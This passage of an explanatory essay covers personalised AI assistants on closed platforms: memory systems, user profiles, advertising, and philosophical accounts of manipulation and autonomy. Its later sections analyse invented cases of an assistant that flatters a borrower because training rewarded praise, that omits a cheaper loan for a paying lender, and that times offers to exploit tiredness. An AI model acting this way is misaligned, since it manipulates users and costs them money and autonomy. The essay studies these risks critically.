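# Personalised AI assistants inside closed platforms: persuasion, dependence, user autonomy and platform power

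## What a personalised assistant on a closed platform is

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that may also act for them, such as by booking a table or filling in a form. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Google's Gemini and Meta AI, which Meta has built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, do much the same things. Personalisation means changing an assistant's replies or actions according to what the company that owns it knows or has inferred about an individual user. Most people reach these assistants through a closed platform, a service whose owner alone controls the model, the users' data, the outside connections and what outsiders may inspect. The same company therefore holds detailed information about a person and decides what the assistant advising that person is meant to achieve.

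### From language model to assistant

Each of these products runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

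After this stage, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because many documents look like that. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the model's behaviour, turns it into an assistant. In the classic version, people read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements so that it can score any reply. The usual formula for the probability that a person would prefer the first of two replies is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise it can end up producing strange text that happens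 to score well.

The company chooses the assistant's goal at this stage. The ratings may come from paid workers who follow written guidelines, or from users who press a thumbs-up button. The company could also reward replies that are followed by the user returning the next day. The mathematics works equally well with any of these signals, but the resulting assistants may behave quite differently.

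Post-training usually produces one model for everybody, and replies are personalised mostly through the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, gives the example of someone who asks about restaurants and mentions living in Chicago's Wicker Park neighbourhood. The reply lists places nearby, with no change to the model's weights. The platform owner can get the same effect even if the user mentions nothing personal, by adding text to the window out of the user's sight. That text may include account settings, past purchases, notes kept from earlier conversations (the assistant's memory) or a summary of the person's traits and habits (a user profile).

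Developers can also fine-tune a model, changing its weights to suit particular users. According to Sampson and Bogen, they mostly do this for whole professions or groups and seldom for a single person. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question may therefore get different answers from the same model, because OpenAI's software has given it different text.

### What makes it a platform

Economists define a platform as a firm that connects groups who want to reach one another, such as buyers and sellers, or viewers and advertisers. Each group makes the service more valuable to the others, so the firm often lets one group use it for free and earns money from another.

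ChatGPT began as a product for one group, its users, and during 2026 became a platform in the economist's sense, serving advertisers and software developers as well. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch, and that it helps pay for the free version. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026), a review of the products OpenAI announced in September, describes full apps that outside developers build inside ChatGPT, which are listed in a directory and recommended automatically in conversation.

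A recommender system is the software that a platform with thousands of sellers or videos uses to choose what each visitor sees first. It logs what people click, watch and buy, estimates how likely each visitor is to respond to each item, and ranks the items by that estimate. Targeted advertising commonly ranks ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click, so a $1 bid with a 3 per cent chance (3 cents) beats a $2 bid with a 1 per cent chance (2 cents).

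An assistant can contain a recommender system, as ChatGPT now does for apps and advertisements. But a recommender system selects from things other people have made, while an assistant composes its own replies. It can also give reasons, respond to objections and continue the conversation for as many turns as the user likes.

### Four separate controls

Closed platforms are older than AI. In the 1990s, the American internet provider AOL steered its subscribers towards partners. The broadcaster CBS paid to supply the sports content, and a flower seller paid to be the default florist. Closing a platform can also protect its users. Apple decides which programs may run on an iPhone, which makes it harder for malicious software to get in. Some platforms are only partly closed. Microsoft alone owns the design of Windows, but anyone may write programs for it and many manufacturers sell computers that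 run it.

The table compares three large assistant services with an open-weight model running on the user's own computer, taking each of the owner's four controls in turn. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download.

| Who controls | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its goals | OpenAI | Google | Meta | The user picks the model and can retrain it; the developer set its original goals |
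| The user's data | OpenAI stores it; users can delete memories and switch off chat history | Google stores it, and has offered to draw on search history as well | Meta stores it, and also runs the social apps around it | The user, on their own disk |
| Outside connections | OpenAI, through its app directory and choice of partners | Google | Meta | The user |
| What outsiders may inspect | OpenAI decides what to publish | Google decides what to publish | Meta decides what to publish; it released the weights of its earlier Llama models | Anyone can study the weights; the training data often stays private |

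A platform can sell advertisers the use of its data about users without handing over the data itself. OpenAI states that advertisers get no access to private conversations, but its own advertising system uses the current conversation to choose an advertisement. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT.

A platform's connections to outside companies are the strongest reason to dispute calling it "closed". OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes an "open ecosystem", and developers can now offer their own products to ChatGPT's users. Subscribers can also use their ChatGPT plan inside other companies' apps, an arrangement that Shipper reports began with about 15 partners. But OpenAI owns the app directory and the software that selects which app to suggest, and it sets the terms for developers and can revise them.

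Users rarely notice that the platform controls what outsiders can inspect. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. An outsider can partly test this by asking the same question many times from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the replies, but cannot read the instructions and profile text that went into a reply, or the scores used in post-training. The company's statement may well be accurate, but people outside the company have only weak means of checking it. Publishing the model's weights would not settle the question either, because much of the personalisation happens in the service around the model.

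Running a model at home reverses most of this. The user escapes continuing control, because nobody else can change the model's goals later or read what the user types into it, unless the user connects it to a service that can. But a model that fits on an ordinary computer is weaker than those the companies run in their data centres, and the user has to maintain it and keep it secure. It also keeps the habits of its post-training, so if the developer's raters rewarded flattery, the downloaded copy will flatter.

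### How many people use them

OpenAI said in October 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. CTV News reported 900 million weekly users in late February. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), published in August, gives the figure for Gemini. The ChatGPT and Gemini figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once that month.

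Meta's reach is larger still. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of the company's apps. Meta can offer an assistant to roughly that many people, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them talk to it. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in August, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by late October.

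All of these are the companies' own counts, and OpenAI's may include some people twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. According to the footnote, OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts or clears their cookies could be counted more than once. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Even if one entry in six were a duplicate, a billion people would remain.

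### How an older worry reached assistants

The unease about personalisation comes from advertising and recommender systems. Sampson and Bogen list critics' earlier objections to these systems. Shops could set prices by guessing how much each customer would pay. Advertising systems used race, gender or health, sometimes through proxies such as a person's other interests, and people who saw only what they already liked might end up with no shared body of information. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which date from the early 2010s, added little to these concerns because they recognised a limited set of requests and people did not ask them for advice on personal decisions such as whether to leave a job.

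Assistants built on language models changed that. In April 2024, a group led from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which they called the first systematic treatment of the subject. The book-length paper has 57 authors, most of them at Google and some at universities. They defined an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, "in line with the user’s expectations". By this definition, an assistant that steers its user towards a sponsor's product against the user's expectations is failing at its function, even if it serves its owner well.

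Gabriel and colleagues argued that an assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, rather than simply do as the user says. They treated personalisation as a benefit that carries a risk, since an assistant's fluency, ability to act and fit to the individual make it especially helpful but also leave people open to inappropriate influence. Their chapters covered influence, human-like design, relationships, trust and privacy. They wrote that a good relationship with an assistant should preserve the user's autonomy and should not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". They also criticised an evaluation gap, in which researchers mostly tested models in isolation and seldom studied the effects on the people using them.

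The report by Gabriel and colleagues mainly raised questions, relying mostly on argument and foresight at a time when few people had used an assistant with a long memory. It came from a company that owns one of these platforms, and none of its twenty chapters is mainly about market power or switching costs. Later writers have added those economic questions, and experimenters have begun to measure some of the effects that Gabriel and colleagues could only anticipate.

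The technical and economic questions are connected, because the way an assistant uses data, a profile and a training goal to produce replies affects what users do, how hard it is for them to leave and how much power the owner has. Suppose that over several weeks of conversation someone mentions a bad back, a tight budget and a quarrel with a sister. The owner's software condenses these remarks into a profile. The model uses the profile to answer the person's questions, and its post-training has already settled what counts as a good reply. The person then buys a particular mattress, or decides not to ring the sister. After a year of such exchanges, a rival assistant would have none of this background, which gives the person a reason to stay. The owner also holds similar records on many other people and can change the training goal for all of them in a single update.

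## How an assistant builds and uses a picture of one user

A language model keeps nothing between requests, because each request starts with a blank context window. Anything an assistant seems to remember about a person comes from other software that the platform owner runs around the model. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) divides that software's work into four steps: capturing what may be worth keeping, storing it, retrieving it when a new request arrives, and maintaining it as facts change.

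### What the software collects

All the large services get their information about a user mainly from chats. Users can also write standing instructions, a short text included in every conversation, saying for example that they run a bakery and want brief answers. Vonk (2026) found in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters for these instructions on free accounts and 5,000 on paid ones. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists two other sources, files in the user's library and the contents of connected apps such as Gmail.

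Google already holds much of the user data that its rivals have to ask for. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on other Google services. Google says these include Gmail, Calendar, Drive, YouTube history, the photo library, and records from Search, Maps and Shopping. Before Gemini can use photos to personalise replies, the user must switch on face grouping, pick out their own face and let Google estimate where photos with no recorded location were taken.

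Meta says its assistant uses a person's age, gender and location, along with interests it derives from the posts and advertisements they look at on its social apps. MediaPost's *Meta's AI Assistant Makes Recommendations Based On 'Memory'* quotes Meta's example of someone asking for a family outing. Meta AI suggests concert tickets and a place for brunch, based on the home town on their Facebook profile, the country-music videos they have watched, and its memory that they have a partner and two young children.

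Much of this material concerns other people, such as the senders of emails and the friends in photos. Google's help page promises replies that use "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", but most of those people will never have seen the consent screen. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* raises the same concern about other people's data leaving a user's phone for a company's servers. The platform's owner may also find further uses for the data. Sattelberg's *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (2026) reports a change to Google's privacy policy that suggests the data could be used for advertising.

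### From conversations to a profile

OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT stores memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that the 2024 version kept a list of separate notes, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that condenses past chats without the user asking. Since June 2026 a stronger version has maintained and continually revised a broad written summary. Some users can still switch back to the list.

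Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older system for its assistant, Claude, that rewrote a single summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and a newer one that saves short entries by topic during the conversation. Meta AI also saves individual details, and shows "Memory updated" under the message that prompted the change. Gemini's summary, which Google introduced in November 2026, sorts information under headings for background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*.

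The format affects how easily anyone can check an entry. A single note usually comes from one remark, so the user can recognise it and say whether it is right. A summary combines dozens of remarks, and the software that writes it has to decide what they show about the user. Sampson and Bogen describe a third format, in which a separate model compresses a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers. Even the developer may struggle to tell which traits the numbers represent, and a user could hardly edit them.

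### Finding the relevant entries

Several years of chats would not fit in most context windows, and irrelevant notes can spoil an answer, so the software has to select which notes to use. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. A small model computes one list for each stored note and another for the new request, and the software looks for notes whose lists are similar to the request's. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits", although the two phrases share no words.

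A search by similarity alone would treat a five-year-old note like one from last week. In *Generative Agents*, a 2023 experiment with 25 simulated characters, researchers at Stanford University and Google therefore scored each memory for recency and importance as well as relevance. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the software adds the three together. For a question about loans, a note from last month about card debt might score 0.8 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.9 for relevance (2.4 in total). A mortgage enquiry from four years ago might score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 (1.6 in total), and yesterday's remark about the dog 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1 (1.3 in total). If there is room for only two notes, the software leaves out the remark about the dog. Commercial assistants may well weigh these factors differently.

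The software then copies the chosen entries into the context window beside the user's question. Android Authority (2026) reports that Gemini brings in only the most relevant personal items. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for personal context only when doing so is likely to improve the reply. ChatGPT can also use that context to word a web search, so a note about someone's diet may determine which restaurants the model can choose from before it starts writing its reply.

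The help pages for ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude all describe personalisation that leaves the model's weights unchanged, and none describes a separately trained model for each customer. The companies do train their shared models on users' conversations, subject to settings that differ between them. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a licence plate number that Gemini found in a photograph and included in a reply. Google does not train the model directly on the photo library. It trains on prompts and replies, after steps to filter or obscure personal data, so that the model gets better at finding any user's licence plate when asked. This training changes the model for everyone, and deleting the chat later does not reverse it.

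### One request with two profiles

OpenAI has published pairs of ChatGPT replies, each pair answering one request with and without memory. In one pair, a user asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can control its flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist of parts and leaves the user to work out which are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, recommends a particular trigger by product code, and warns that probably no single trigger will run both flashes automatically.

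A request for financial advice works the same way, with more at stake. A user might type only "Which loan should I take?" The table gives two invented but plausible replies, one based on an empty profile and the other on a profile that records $10,000 of credit-card debt, a recent divorce and a dislike of paperwork.

| | Empty profile | Profile with the three entries |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Explains the main kinds of loan and how to compare their total cost | Assumes the loan is for clearing the cards; warns about any account still in both spouses' names |
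| Tone | Neutral, like a bank leaflet | Warmer and more direct, perhaps with a word about a difficult year |
| Options offered | Personal loan, credit union, borrowing against a home, card with an interest-free period | Two loans for paying off the cards, with the one that needs no documents first |
| Questions to the user | Amount, purpose, income and other debts | Income, and whether the divorce settlement is final |

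The second reply is more useful in most respects. It addresses the likely problem at once, and its warning about joint accounts could save the person trouble. But the third entry has also changed the order of the options, which can cost the person money. For example, the loan without documents might cost 15 per cent a year, while a credit union that requires payslips and bank statements might charge 10 per cent, both over five years. The monthly payment on a loan of P at a monthly rate r over n months is Pr/(1 − (1 + r)^−n). On $10,000, that is about $238 a month for the first loan and $212 for the second, a difference of roughly $1,500 in total.

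The profile entry is the same for a user who would gladly pay $1,500 to avoid the forms and for one who once complained to the assistant about a tax return and would be appalled to learn how much that remark had cost them. A careful reply would give both prices and let the user choose. Whether the model writes such a reply depends largely on its post-training.

If the user had typed the three facts into the empty assistant, the two replies would have been much more alike, and the user would have known what the advice was based on. With the profile, the software picks the facts, and the user may not notice that the interest-free card has disappeared from the list. People can run a rough version of this comparison themselves, since Gemini has a button that regenerates a reply without personalisation and ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat.

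### What users gain

The most obvious benefit is that users repeat themselves less. A person with a gluten allergy can mention it once and get suitable recipes from then on, and someone who needs short sentences or large headings does not have to ask for them each time. Woodward describes standing in line at a tyre shop while Gemini supplied the tyre size, suggested tyres that suited the family's long road trips and found the licence plate number. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) criticises how companies sell memory but grants that not having to explain everything again is a real relief for a parent with two children and a business.

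Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's internal tests comparing ChatGPT's 2025 memory system with its 2026 replacement. Correct recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, following the user's preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and staying accurate over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent.

These are large gains for a single year, though the new system still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of the tests. Such a failure is only a nuisance when the user prefers quiet restaurants, but it is dangerous when the assistant ignores the gluten allergy. The tests check only whether ChatGPT used the right information about a person. Good personal advice requires this, but the tests don't measure whether people who get such advice choose better loans.

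### What the software concludes

A profile contains the system's conclusions about a user as well as the user's own statements. Gaertner argues that it holds people's own words less than "what a system decided you meant". Woodward, of Google, gives the example that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photographs of someone at a golf course that they love golf, when they were there for their son, who plays. Woodward also warns of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics, and says it may mishandle changes in relationships, such as divorces.

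The person can notice the golf mistake because they start getting suggestions about golf. Other wrong conclusions would be much harder to spot. If the software had inferred from a few anxious questions that the borrower was bad with money, its advice might become more cautious, and the borrower couldn't tell why from the reply.

An assistant's conclusions about a user also go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner ideas during a trip to Singapore and later, back home in California, wanted a takeaway that was still open. ChatGPT suggested places that deliver in Singapore at 5:19 in the morning. The newer system is meant to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as a past trip once July is over. That update is fairly easy because the trip has a date. A divorce has no set date on which it stops being recent, so an assistant may still be giving a borrower sympathetic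 financial advice long after they have remarried.

The companies have different rules for what their assistants remember about sensitive subjects. By default, Anthropic keeps health, race, religion, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory. Users can choose to include these subjects, but Claude never saves criminal history, immigration status, government identity numbers or financial account numbers. Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about matters such as health. Meta AI saves details on certain topics only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that the user shares.

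Filters like these work best on plain statements. A weekly appointment at a dialysis clinic reveals an illness even if no entry names one, and an assistant with access to the calendar can use the appointment directly. Strict filters can also exclude useful health information, such as an allergy. Anthropic argues for its opt-in setting by saying that some people are tired of repeatedly explaining such things.

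### What users can see, correct and delete

Default settings matter a lot because many people never change them. Gemini's memory of past chats has spread quickly. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported in February that it was reaching free accounts worldwide, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, which announced the feature for Canada, states that the setting is on by default. Meta AI began remembering details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025).

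The table compares personal accounts on the four assistants, based on the companies' help pages and announcements. The sources for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude date from 2026, and those for Meta's assistant date from 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources besides chats | Library files, standing instructions, connected apps | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube, Search, Maps, Shopping | Profile details and activity on Meta's apps | Tasks that Claude carries out in the cloud |
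| Default | Varies with plan, region and settings | Past chats on; connected apps off | Saves relevant details automatically | Memory on; sensitive topics off |
| What the user can view | A summary, and some of the sources behind a reply | A summary by category, with a history of changes | A list of saved details | A list of topics, each open to editing |
| What can survive a deletion | A saved memory, after the user deletes the chat it came from | A fact in a connected app, after the user deletes the chat | A detail the user has discussed recently | A memory entry, after the user deletes the chat |

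Gemini's summary is officially available only to adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country. Gemini's memory depends on a setting that saves the user's activity. Vonk points out that Google uses saved activity to train its models, so people who want Gemini to remember them also give Google training data.

Deleting something completely can take several steps on any of these services. A ChatGPT user who wants to remove information about the divorce has to delete the saved memory, the chats that mention it and any relevant file, and disconnect the email account if it contains the lawyer's letters. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the information. Switching memory off leaves the old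 chats in place, and ChatGPT may infer the same thing from them again if the user switches it back on. Google also tells users to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because either could supply the fact again.

Claude's newer memory system is easier to read than the old one but harder to clear in one respect. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the synthesis, but now the entries stay until the user deletes them one by one or resets the whole memory. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer temporary chats, which avoid much of this trouble because they add nothing to memory. These chats are not deleted immediately. Anthropic, for example, keeps its version, incognito chats, for 30 days by default.

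The companies also differ in how much they claim to show. Anthropic says its list contains everything Claude remembers about a person. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may omit details, including some it considers unsuitable for a summary, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. A borrower who finds no mention of the divorce in ChatGPT's summary therefore can't be sure that the divorce didn't affect the advice.

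## When influence is manipulation and what autonomy requires

An assistant that recommends anything has to put some options first and leave others out, so it can't avoid influencing its user. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about what counts. Three invented cases, all involving the borrower with $10,000 of credit-card debt, illustrate the disagreement.

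- The sponsored list: the assistant leaves out the credit union's 10 per cent loan because a lender that charges 15 per cent pays the platform owner.
- The late-night offer: the assistant's records show that this borrower agrees to things most readily at about eleven at night, after a bad day. It tells them so, and sends its loan advice at eleven.
- The flattery: the borrower plans to clear the cards by borrowing more to open a food truck, and the assistant calls the plan brave and well thought out. Nobody at the company wanted this. The people who rated replies during post-training preferred the ones that praised them, and the model picked up the habit.

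### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she points out that summer evenings bring in more customers, or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens to sack them and has the authority to do it. In both cases they know what she is doing and make up their own minds. She manipulates them if she makes the same threat without that authority, because they are then deciding about a situation she has made up.

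Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It usually exploits a weakness in how the person decides, and it is more worrying the more closely it targets an individual, but only the hiding is strictly necessary, and it must be intentional. Manipulation need not involve a lie or leave anyone worse off. Suppose you love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink as a result. Your friends have manipulated you, even though you made what you yourself consider the better choice. If they instead waved a martini under your nose, that would not be manipulation, because you could see what they were doing.

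Nobody is aware of everything that shapes a decision, so this definition needs some limit on what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions about what influences them, and that a hidden influence violates those assumptions. Smokers assume that a health ministry put the grim pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put them there, they would rightly feel manipulated.

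Robert Noggle's account starts from how the influence affects the person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes his 1996 definition of manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". The norms are ordinary standards, such as that a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. In 2025 Noggle broadened this into a "Mistake Account", which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. It also counts giving in against one's own better judgement as a mistake, so it covers nagging and emotional blackmail.

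Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. On this account, people act manipulatively when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. A health app's reminder to meditate is not manipulative if the company chose it because it helps users see why they might meditate, but it is if the company chose it to increase use of the app, without regard to whether it showed users any reasons. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference" because, as Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested someone lazy, while many manipulators plan with great care.

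| | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored list | Manipulation: the borrower assumes the list reflects merit | Manipulation: it aims to leave a false belief about the cheapest loan | Manipulation: the owner chose the omission for the fee |
| Late-night offer | Not manipulation: the borrower knows about the timing | 1996: only if the offer stirs up misplaced fear or desire. 2025: yes, if the borrower gives in against their own judgement | Manipulation: the assistant picked the hour because it works |
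| Flattery | Not manipulation: nobody intended to hide anything | The borrower's belief falls short, but nobody attempted to bring that about | Probably manipulation: training selected praise for approval, not for the reasons it reveals |

The accounts disagree most about the late-night offer. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road. They judge that these messages were not manipulative, but say manipulation would be a worry if Uber secretly timed them to when a driver's bills fell due. If the timing of the loan offer is open, they would say the borrower either can resist and is moved by a bad reason, or can't resist and is coerced. These two options don't seem to cover every case. Someone who knows exactly why the offer arrives at eleven, could close the app and takes the loan anyway has not been coerced, yet the assistant has used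 their tiredness against them.

Klenk supports this point with cases of open manipulation. In one, an employee competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping to cause a relapse. In another, a marketing expert approaching thirty keeps seeing advertisements for baby products and starts to doubt her decision not to have children, even though she knows exactly how the targeting works. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's trick would stop being manipulation once the customer saw through it, so whether the salesman was manipulative would depend on how alert the customer was. On that view, governments might choose to teach people to spot tricks rather than restrain the companies that use them.

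Susser and colleagues partly answer this by separating manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick can therefore be a manipulative practice even when it fails, but the distinction doesn't help resolve the open cases.

Klenk's account handles those cases better but counts a great deal of ordinary influence as manipulative. A parent who distracts a toddler from the sweets is manipulative by this standard, and so is most selling. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulative" as a description that leaves open whether the act was wrong. Anyone who wants to use the word as a criticism will need a further argument about which indifferent influences are bad.

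Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests asking instead which feature of an influence prompts the charge, and whether that feature is objectionable. This is a sensible way to assess assistants. The sponsored list is objectionable because of its concealment, the late-night offer because it exploits a weakness, and flattery because it makes the assistant an unreliable judge of the borrower's plans. A disclosure rule would help with the concealment but do little about the other two problems.

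### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The flattery case is hard to classify because most accounts of manipulation assume the manipulator wants something. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate four criteria used in definitions of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how anyone could check for each in an AI system.

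A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its score passes through a person's state of mind. In the flattery case one does, because praise puts the rater in a good mood, which raises the rating. But a model may fail to learn what its training rewards, and it may also manipulate without any such incentive, by imitating manipulative text.

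Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how that effect serves some objective. This does not assume that the system has a mind. One definition they review, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. A practical test would be to change whether flattery is rewarded and observe how the assistant responds. An assistant that praises only the people who respond to praise, and becomes blunt with those who reward bluntness, comes closer to meeting the definition than one that praises everybody's plans out of habit. Researchers have not agreed on how much of this is enough to establish intent. Dropping intent from the definition of manipulation also creates a problem, because a single harmful reply that a system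 tried at random during training would then count.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The borrower can see the compliment but may not know that a rating process produced it. Asking users is an unreliable way to measure covertness because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

Carroll and colleagues consider testing for harm by asking whether the person would have been better off without the action. Choosing a comparison is hard, because the borrower might also have opened the food truck after a neutral reply, or after talking to a friend instead of an assistant. Leaving harm out, as some researchers propose, would make a maths tutor count as manipulative for changing what its pupils believe, even though they asked it to. The European Union's AI Act includes significant harm in its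 ban on manipulative systems.

By these criteria, there is a clear incentive for the flattery, and it is at least partly covert. Whether it does harm depends on what happens with the food truck. Finding out whether it is intended would require testing the model. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers wanting it, and they think precautions are probably justified.

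The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four main views on whether a system without intentions can manipulate. The first is that it can, because manipulation doesn't require intention, and the second is that it can't, because manipulation does. The third is that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and the fourth is that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, from Cardiff University, presents a further view from Klenk's later work, that an influence can be non-accidental because of what a system is for, even if nobody planned the particular effect. A YouTube recommender built to maximise engagement is an example. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could look to the intention of the designers, the product or the user, or rely on harm that somebody should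 have foreseen.

Klenk's 2021 article suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems could not understand cause and effect, let alone what a reason is. That premise is now outdated, since current assistants can explain the reasons for and against a loan quite well. It is still unclear whether their training rewards them for doing so when a compliment would earn a better rating.

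On a closed platform, the owner's conduct is easier to judge than the model's inner workings. A company that never checked whether its assistant flatters users may have been negligent. If it measured the flattery and kept it because users come back for it, the company intends the influence. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which happened, because the company keeps its test results private.

### What autonomy requires

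*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation harms people's autonomy, and that this harm is deeper than any loss of money. Susser and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author" of their own life. Autonomy cannot mean freedom from all influence, since everyone grows up among other people. Being part author of one's life takes at least three things, and a person can have any two without the third.

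One requirement of autonomy is the competence to reflect, which means understanding a situation, weighing reasons and acting on the conclusion. The late-night offer targets this competence directly by arriving when the borrower is least able to reflect. Flattery may weaken it more slowly, because a person who hears no criticism gets little practice at answering it.

Autonomy also requires values that are one's own. All values come from somewhere, so the usual test is whether the person would still stand by a value after learning how they acquired it. Suppose the assistant keeps treating debt as a normal way to pay for holidays, and after a year the borrower agrees. If they then learned that a lender's advertising budget had shaped those remarks, they might not mind, or they might feel tampered with. Carroll and colleagues propose asking people beforehand what they want a system to do to them,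 and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The later answer is weaker evidence, since the change may have produced the approval.

A person also needs a real range of options. The borrower looking at the sponsored list may reflect carefully and know exactly what they value, and still overpay by about $1,500 because the list leaves out the credit union. Carroll and colleagues say that a system that hides results from someone who relies on it could be exercising coercive power. Coercion seems the wrong word for a restriction the borrower doesn't know about, but it does leave them fewer options. Adding options isn't enough by itself, because fifty loans that nobody can compare give less real choice than three good ones with their prices.

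This division helps answer an objection from the philosopher Sarah Buss, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away people's autonomy, because they still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person might well accept some manipulation, as people do in courtship. She is right that the capacity to choose usually survives. But that capacity belongs mainly to the first of autonomy's requirements, and someone can exercise it while choosing from a list that omits the best loan. Researchers who study real conversations for "disempowerment potential" take a similarly broad view of what someone can lose, and look for damage to people's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

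### Power that goes unused

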